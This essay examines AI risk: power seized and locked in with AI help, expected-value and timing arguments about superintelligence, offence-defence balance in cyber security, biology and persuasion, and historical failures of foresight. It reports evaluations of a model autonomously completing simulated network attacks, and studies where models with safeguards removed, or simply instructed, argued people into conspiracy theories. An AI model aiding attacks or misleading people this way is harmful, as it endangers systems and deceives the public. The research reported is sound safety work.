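People who seize power with the help of AI might make their own values permanent, which would be a permanent loss even without mass death. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how, while AI is rapidly improving itself, a small group could use AI of middling ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Later systems might be wise enough to restore the balance of power, but the same group would control them, so nobody else could ask them to. This danger would probably come before that of machines seizing power for themselves, since a takeover is easier when powerful people are willing to help.

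Amodei adds a reason such a regime could last. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel most people are willing to be, but machines might have no such limits. The correction delay in Wiener's argument about speed would then become permanent.

Good values could become permanent too. In his hopeful essay, Amodei imagines an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. But even well-meaning people would take a risk by fixing their values for ever. If European governments had done so in 1700, slavery would still be legal in their colonies. People today may be making similar mistakes without knowing it.

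Amodei also thinks that good has an advantage, because people's intuitions about fairness and cooperation build on one another in a way that their destructive impulses often do not. For example, people who agree that children should not die of a preventable disease can easily come to agree that this applies to everyone's children. If he is right, good values tend to win in the long run, but only while people can still change their minds and act on the change, so it is even more important not to let anyone make their values permanent.

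### A likely success with a bad average

The effect of a very large loss is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of a gain of 10 and a 10 percent chance of a loss of 100. Its expected value is:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 9 − 10 = −1

The good outcome is nine times as likely as the bad one, but the project is still a slightly bad bet. Someone who considers only the more likely outcome would go ahead with a project they would reject if they weighed both outcomes by size and probability.

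When the loss is ten times the gain, the project is worth starting only if the chance of success is above ten in eleven, or about 90.9 percent. The expected value changes from negative to positive between 90 and 91 percent. Nobody can estimate the odds for superintelligence to within one percentage point, or say with any precision how much worse the bad outcome would be, so a calculation like this cannot settle whether to build it.

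The expected-value calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on. If engineers cut the chance of failure from 10 to 5 percent, the expected value rises by 5.5, from −1 to +4.5. If they instead increase the gain by 50 percent, it rises by only 4.5. Amodei gives a related reason for usually writing about risks. He expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits anyway, but thinks people's actions can greatly change the dangers.

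### Should the prophecy of doom count for more?

In his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when a technology could affect the whole future of humanity, people should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. One reason was that large projects can fail in many ways and succeed in only a few. Evolution can make mistakes without disaster because it takes small steps, but modern technology takes large ones. Jonas also thought that technological developments gather momentum, so people soon lose the chance to correct them. Above all, he thought that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He thought people could risk everything to prevent the greatest evil, but not to gain the greatest good, because humanity can live without it.

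Some current proposals follow a similar rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, calls for conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities. The limits would stop development before anyone trains such a system, and the proposal warns that even a five-year pause might not be long enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) discusses the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025. The statement's signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. In a poll by the institute, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

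The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution can also cause harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strict rule against taking risks forbids every option, because each carries some risk. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market for fear of side effects, some patients will die for lack of it. Sunstein thinks such a rule seems workable only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

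The American Enterprise Institute made a similar reply to the 2025 statement. It argued that stopping alone would delay innovation in the United States and give China an enormous advantage, citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion working toward superintelligence. This argument has much less force against an agreement that China also keeps.

Sunstein's objection is decisive against a rule that forbids all risk. Jonas's rule is narrower, since it covers only bets on the future of humanity, and Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe. But Jonas's rule works best when only one option could end in disaster, and here both sides can claim to be preventing one. Someone who expects China to build superintelligence first and use it to rule the world will see an American pause as the reckless choice.

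### The cost of delay

Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might one day misuse the same technology. If a cure is delayed, patients who die before it arrives never benefit from it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which will kill everyone now alive unless medicine improves enormously. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist.

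A rough calculation shows why this view can justify great risks. A woman of 40 who can expect to live another 40 years could expect about 110 more if AI doubled the human lifespan to 150, as Amodei hopes. If a superintelligence would either do this or kill everyone at once, building it would lengthen her expected life as long as the chance of disaster was below 64 percent. If success would give her another 1,000 years, the limit would be 96 percent.

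Bostrom's models are more careful because they allow for, among other things, progress in safety research and the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He still finds that a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But in the summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he writes that it would often be best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

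We can estimate when such a pause would be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or roughly 0.7 percent, die each year. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is now 20 percent. If everyone waits a year, 0.7 percent of people die before they can benefit. On the person-affecting view, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research cuts the danger to below about 19.4 percent. A pause therefore makes sense only while researchers are learning quickly. They may learn fastest when they have the finished system to study, which would favour pausing late.

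Waiting can also be dangerous, because companies may already be running systems that could cause harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this danger with how much a month of extra research would reduce the danger from later development. Suppose the total danger still ahead is 10 percent and a month of research removes a twentieth of it, or half a percentage point. If waiting that month adds 0.2 percentage points of danger, the delay is worth it. This version of the model assumes that the lab then continues exactly as it would have without the delay. In practice, it might have more computing power by then and move faster.

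The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that it leaves out future generations. His comparison with surgery fits each person alive today, who has a fatal condition, but not humanity as a whole, which survives because children replace their parents. Jonas would allow a desperate gamble to save humanity, but that exception would not cover building a superintelligence to defeat aging, because aging does not threaten humanity's survival.

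Bostrom acknowledges in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, makes the same charge against a recent essay by Amodei, and calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

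Even people who care about the future of humanity might accept some risk. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, though it calls any such figure very speculative. Selfish decision-makers who want to live longer should accept more risk. Better safety techniques therefore might not always make the world safer. If a company will launch at a 30 percent risk but not at 50 percent, a technique that lowers the risk from 50 to 30 percent will lead it to launch when it otherwise would not have.

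### What past technologies can show

Optimists can also point to history. Kurzweil asked how many people in 2000 would want to go back to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives that almost everyone led two centuries earlier. Amodei notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, and that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half. Joy agreed that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably. Few people on either side deny that technology has done more good than harm so far.

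The disagreement is about what this record can predict. People can use an average to predict common results, but it is of very little use for predicting rare and extreme ones. Suppose people had invented 100 major technologies, and each had a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. They would still have a 37 percent chance of getting through all 100 unharmed, and their average would look excellent. If each had a 10 percent chance, the odds of getting through would be only about one in 38,000, so a clean record is better evidence against high risks than against low ones. Even this inference needs some care, because if one of the technologies had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to record it.

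The first atomic test, in July 1945, is a real example. Joy reports that the physicists worried the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that a revised calculation put the danger at three in a million. Edward Teller, who made the original calculation, said he was later able to rule out the danger entirely. The atmosphere did not catch fire, but a safe test was almost certain whether the true danger was three in a million or zero, so the result does not show which figure was right.

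A good record is also a better guide if the next technology resembles the earlier ones. Joy thought self-copying technologies did not, because a bomb explodes only once, while one self-copying robot can become many. Kurzweil replied that computer viruses also copy themselves, and he estimated that the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. He expected a far stronger response to anything that could kill people. The comparison is encouraging, but people learned to fight computer viruses by surviving many attacks and repairing the damage, and they could not learn that way from a first attack that killed most of them.

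## Do the same abilities help protectors and attackers equally?

Fighting computer viruses takes much the same skills as writing them. If a machine improves those skills for everyone, the outcome depends on which side benefits more. The offence-defence balance is how far a technology favours attackers over defenders, at equal effort. The term comes from military studies, and people use it loosely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes several meanings, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage an attack does, and how difficult it is to carry out.

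Some optimists argue that better machines should help attackers and protectors about equally. As evidence, they cite deaths in war, which show no clear long-run trend although weapons have improved enormously. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defense. A country may lose few people because it is easy to defend, or because both sides are too frightened to fight.

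### Why attackers may gain first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both sides invest more. In simple models of ground invasions and computer attacks, they found that extra investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

Their idea is easiest to follow with a program that contains 100 flaws. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw she finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that he finds and she misses:

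usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find 10 percent of them. On average, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed and can use those. If better tools raise each side's share to 50 percent, the attacker has 25. At 90 percent the number falls back to 9, and at 99 percent it is about one. Both sides improve equally at every stage, but the attacker benefits first and the defender later. As War on the Rocks explains the argument, the defender eventually finds every flaw, leaving nothing to exploit.

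This assumes that the defender repairs what she finds. If she repairs only a share *r* of it, the formula becomes:

usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*)

If the defender repairs a tenth of the flaws she finds, the attacker has about 10 to use when each side finds 10 percent, 48 when each finds half, and 82 when each finds 90 percent. As long as *r*, the share of found flaws she repairs, is below one half, every improvement in searching helps the attacker, and the later stage when it would help the defender never comes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that the defenders' later advantage depends on companies paying for defence, and that attackers gain if only they invest.

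### Cyber security: finding flaws and repairing them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried it on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16 steps and never finished.

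AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, the improvement could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Both simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network, because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The simulations also tested only attack, so they do not show how much the same model would have helped a defender.

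Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave it first to organisations that look after important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, and thought that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In the formula's terms, Anthropic wanted defenders to have a higher *p* than attackers for a while.

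Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners working on defense found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By the time of the update, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws and knew of fixes for 75. Many of the reports were recent, and software companies normally allow 90 days before they make a flaw public. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to write fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Companies that searched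 their own code with a publicly available model fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers.

The backlog has since grown. In a saved copy of its public dashboard from 22 May, Anthropic listed 1,596 flaws of all severities that it had reported to open-source projects, and 97 known repairs. By 2 November, it listed 5,087 flaws and 629 repairs. The share repaired doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still open tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. The true number of repairs is probably somewhat higher, because projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

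Only 12 percent of the flaws have been repaired, far below the half that defenders need in the formula. Defenders are better off than this suggests, because Anthropic reports the flaws privately and attackers may not yet be able to search for them as well. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) adds a reason to tell maintainers about flaws. The legal scholar Swire argues that software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and that programmers act when they learn of them. By contrast, an army gains little by publishing a map of its minefields, since outsiders can't teach it much about them.

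However, the head start may be short. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the flaws that defenders have found but not yet repaired.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also finds it suspicious that maintainers had fixed so few of them, and calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. AISI, an outside body, found Mythos Preview ahead of the other models it had tried, which is some evidence against the first claim. But its tests measured staged attacks, not searches through real software, and most of the evidence about real software still comes from Anthropic. If Schneier is right that other models are just as good, the head start was even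 smaller than Anthropic believed.

### Biology: 153 beginners in a laboratory

Researchers can't ask people to make a biological weapon, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with related laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The study used a virus that does not cause disease.

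The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to use the internet without AI. The rest could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Too few people succeeded for the trial to show that AI made no difference. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. There were also some signs that AI helped. Sixty-nine percent of the people with AI kept cells growing, compared with 55 percent of those without. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did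 this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. It does suggest that any help was modest, and much smaller than biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted in a survey. They had expected 27 percent of people with AI to complete the core tasks, and 12 percent of those without.

The models often gave wrong answers on the task of choosing pieces of DNA, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a dish without contaminating it. Trained scientists are better at recognising bad answers and improving their questions. Hong and colleagues think this may be why other researchers have found that AI speeds up experts' work.

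In mid-2025, AI probably helped people who already knew biology more than people who did not. This favours protectors, because far more trained biologists want to cure diseases than to cause them, though AI may also help the rare expert who wants to do harm. Experts' advantage may shrink as models make fewer mistakes that only an expert would notice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case for newer models. But their participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would have made the work harder.

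Biology may still favour attackers in the long run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a defender with a very capable protein-prediction model might still not easily find a cure for a poison that an attacker designed with a weaker one. Even when a model finds a cure, trials and manufacturing delay it, whereas a software company can release a fix overnight.

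### Persuasion: debate champions and charity canvassers

In persuasion, a protector may be a listener who spots a bad argument or a rival who makes a better one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. Participants rated their agreement with a British political proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes.

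The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI models moved people another 4.6 points beyond that. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by about four points.

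Unlike the experiments on bias, the one by Hackenburg and colleagues varied the machine's speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over the returning debaters disappeared. They changed speed and length together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered. It does suggest that the AI won by saying more, because the limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

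The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of claims a group of persuaders made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were almost completely unable to tell when they had heard false ones. If this holds more widely, a liar with a fast model has much the same advantage as an honest campaigner with one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to give more to charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This ability could help charities raise money, but presumably it could also help fraudsters.

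Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore matters much less than the experiment's immediate results suggest, and a persuader who wants a lasting effect may need to talk to people repeatedly.

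### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. They repeated this in two experiments with 2,193 people in total, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), and average belief fell by 10.9 and 14.6 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to the chatbot about something else, such as cats and dogs.

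The researchers then changed parts of the procedure to find out what made it work. Belief still fell when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they replaced the conversation with a single message. It fell by only 3.8 points when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Many of these people cared a great deal about the theories, so it is encouraging that evidence changed their minds at all.

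But claims presented as facts can also persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. This is close to a direct test of the symmetry claim, since the same model argued both sides with similar people. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two shifts could easily be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, gave similar results.

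The two effects differed in some ways. Sixteen percent of the people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people who had been misled ended up believing the theory less than before they were misled. In a later experiment with four newer models, participants wrote imaginary social media posts. Arguments against a theory greatly reduced the share who would post in its favour, while arguments for it had little effect on what participants would post.

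The makers of a model can also influence whether it helps protectors more than attackers. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still reduced belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes started to argue for a theory and ended up arguing against it. Among the newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to raise belief. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instruction. A model told to be accurate can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

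### What decides who gains

The three fields differ most in how long repairs take, how much harm one failure does, and what protectors can do if they get a new model first.

| Field | Time to repair | Cost of one failure | Benefit of first access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Days or weeks once somebody starts work, often months in volunteer projects | Usually limited, occasionally very high | Defenders can close gaps before attackers find them |
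| Biology | Often years for a new drug | Possibly a pandemic | Small, unless there is a cure to find and time to make it |
| Persuasion | Minutes for one person, if somebody corrects the claim | Usually one misled person | One campaign gains an advantage over its rivals |

Suppose protectors stop 99 of every 100 attacks. If the attacks are attempts at bank fraud, the bank loses some money but survives. If they are attempts to mislead voters, one voter in 100 is misled, which could matter in a close election but usually won't. If they are attempts to start a pandemic, the protectors have failed, because one attack still causes a pandemic. Helping both sides equally is therefore much more dangerous in biology than in banking or elections, because some of the losses may be permanent.

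Repair time matters, like the correction delay, because an attacker can keep using a flaw until somebody fixes it. AI speeds up finding software flaws more than repairing them, so for now it may help attackers even when defenders are better at searching. This would change if AI could write repairs that maintainers trusted enough to accept with little checking.

Getting access to a model first helps only protectors who can act on the results. Mozilla could, because it controls its own browser and employs people to fix it. A volunteer with 40 unread reports could not, and neither could a small hospital that does not install repairs. In persuasion, it is not clear who the protectors would be, and giving a model to one political party first would not protect voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could go to rich organisations that use the best models, or to the companies that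 build them and decide which positions they will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a large one.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* questions whether deciding which side is ahead is useful, since the aim is to strengthen defence either way. For the open-source flaws still unfixed in November, this probably means paying more people to repair them, because a faster search would mostly add to the backlog.

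## How well were the consequences of earlier technologies foreseen?

Protectors can prepare for a particular harm only if somebody has foreseen it and they have heeded the warning. In a short 1936 article called *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton proposed five causes of people's frequent failure to foresee what their actions will do. His examples came mainly from politics and religion, but each cause has examples in technology too.

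### Merton's five causes

The simplest reason people fail to foresee consequences is ignorance. When manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators in the 1930s, nobody knew enough about the upper atmosphere to predict that these gases would damage it. Merton added that finding things out takes time and effort, so people often have good reason to act before they know everything.

People also make errors with the knowledge they have, often by assuming that whatever worked before will work again. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews gives the example of a computer system for entering doctors' orders. It was supposed to reduce medical errors, but significantly more patients died after it was introduced, because it did not work in practice the way its makers had expected.

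The third cause is that people may want a result so much that they ignore the other effects of their actions. General Motors put lead in petrol because it wanted a smoother engine to help it catch up with Ford.

Basic values can have the same effect when people feel that duty requires an action whatever its consequences. In the 1940s hospitals began giving premature babies large amounts of oxygen in closed incubators. Helping a weak baby breathe seemed obviously right, but the oxygen blinded about 10,000 children before trials in the 1950s identified the cause. The paediatrician William Silverman reports in his 1980 history, *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, that nurses in one trial turned up the oxygen at night for babies assigned to get less, because they thought it wrong to withhold it. After the trials, hospitals cut oxygen so sharply that, as K. W. Cross estimated in 1973, about 16 babies died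 for each one whose sight was saved.

Merton's last cause is that a public prediction can change what it predicts. In the 1990s, programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and very little failed. But little also failed in countries that had done much less, so people still disagree about whether the warning prevented a disaster or exaggerated the risk.

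A prediction can also make itself come true. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe what the British scholar David Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners forecast high demand, just in case, and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast looks correct.

### The Collingridge dilemma

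In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used but could not have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today anyone can see the harm, but changing cars means changing many other technologies that have grown up around them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a mature technology also has supporters who want it to continue. In a town built around the car, these include voters who own petrol stations and garages or live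 in distant suburbs.

Collingridge thought attempts to forecast better would fail. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, he distrusted projects with large units, long building times, high fixed costs and special infrastructure needs, including nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He also wanted several technologies kept in use at once, so that nobody depended on a single one.

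Suppose a region will need either 1,000 megawatts of new electricity or only 300. One large power station costs £1,000 million, and its builders cannot stop halfway. Small stations of 100 megawatts cost £120 million each. If the region needs the full amount, ten small stations cost £200 million more than the large one. If it needs only 300 megawatts, it can stop after three and save £640 million. The small stations therefore have the lower expected cost unless the chance of high demand is above about 76 percent.

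Croy mainly objects that this advice requires the forecasts that Collingridge rejected. Somebody has to judge whether the chance of high demand is above or below 76 percent. A car maker in 1908 could not have calculated the cost of monitoring air pollution that nobody foresaw. Croy also points out that some mistakes are too small to be worth insuring against, and that a less flexible approach may be reasonable in an urgent search, such as the one for an AIDS treatment. He thinks it would be enough to include some easily corrected options among those under development.

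Croy is right that the remedy cannot replace all prediction, but the remedy needs much less prediction. The region's planners don't need to know how many kettles people will own in ten years, only roughly how likely they are to be wrong and what an error would cost. With many technologies, people also learn something about the effects while there is still time to act. Croy's example is the electric car, whose effects were much easier to forecast in 1990 than the petrol car's were in 1908.

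Software has some of the flexibility Collingridge wanted, because its makers can often undo a change. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within days of releasing it. But software can also spread before anyone has learned much about it. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the method behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, new research on predicting which links people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. AI may therefore be easy to change only for a very short early period, especially if firms soon lose the staff who could do the work without it.

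### Leaded petrol

Experts warned of the harm from lead in petrol before most drivers had used it. Thomas Midgley, chief chemist at General Motors, found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped petrol igniting too early in the company's new engine. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter by Needleman and Gee published by the European Environment Agency, describes the warnings that followed. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

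In October 1924 lead poisoning killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and gave another 35 severe symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants. The manufacturers stopped selling leaded petrol in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. Kovarik reports in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an expert on lead poisoning, also thought widespread use of the fuel would be a catastrophic mistake.

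The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by the following January if possible. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the study done for the committee. Doctors examined 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 134 drove on leaded petrol or handled it at work, 57 did the same with ordinary petrol, and 61 had industrial jobs that exposed them to lead. Most of the drivers on leaded petrol came from one company, which had used it only since July 1923.

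The comparison groups were a sensible precaution, but the study could not test Henderson's forecast. He had predicted slow poisoning of a whole population, but the doctors looked at working men after little more than two years. They examined no children, whom lead harms most. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* reports that the committee found "no good reason" to keep the fuel off the market but strongly recommended further independent research. Nobody acted on this, and for decades almost all the research came from the industry and scientists it paid.

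By the mid-1970s, leaded petrol was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe. By then, independent scientists had shown that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than people did before the Industrial Revolution. Even so, Sutton reports that Britain's official Lawther Report of 1980 endorsed the view that there was no firm evidence of a significant danger. When countries removed lead from petrol, lead levels in children's blood fell quickly.

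Nobody in 1925, including Henderson, knew how little lead could damage a child's intelligence, but he was right about the kind of harm and about how slowly people would respond. Needleman and Gee write that experts thought an alcohol additive would work as well as lead and be cleaner, but it would probably have made much less money. More foresight would not have been enough in this case, because the people who had it needed the power to delay the product, or at least money to study it independently.

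### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for use in refrigerators. The gases they replaced were poisonous or flammable, and leaks had killed people in their homes. CFCs did not burn and were not poisonous at ordinary levels. In 1930 Midgley showed this to an audience of chemists by breathing in some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

For four decades, nobody had a good reason to think CFCs were dangerous. The British scientist James Lovelock detected them in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s. In 1973, he and two colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

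A year later, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland described the hazard in the same journal, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they can last for 40 to 150 years and drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone, the gas that protects living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The reactions are:

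Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom that starts the first reaction is released unchanged by the second, so it can start the cycle again. A single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

Even a more careful company could hardly have predicted this in 1930, when scientists were only beginning to work out how ozone forms. Midgley's two inventions are therefore useful to compare, because he had much the same incentives both times, but experts warned him about one harm and could not have described the other.

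The warning of 1974 was also incomplete. Scientists expected the ozone layer to thin slowly, by a few percent. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The forecasts had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles, which make chlorine far more destructive near the poles. Governments still acted faster than they had on leaded petrol. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit production worldwide. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

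People did not foresee the harm from CFCs, but they still controlled them because scientists kept measuring the atmosphere and industry could develop substitutes. This is close to Collingridge's remedy of keeping technologies correctable, except that the damage lasts for generations.

### Two fears that did not come true

The physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere could check this by calculation. The fire would spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot air lost it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report from August 1946, a year after the first test. They assumed more fusion than they thought likely and still found that the air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion supplied it.

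The question suited calculation unusually well because it concerned one physical process, and the physicists did not need to know the exact rate of fusion if even an exaggerated rate was too low. They still ended by saying that the argument was complex, its experimental basis was unsatisfactory, and more work was highly desirable.

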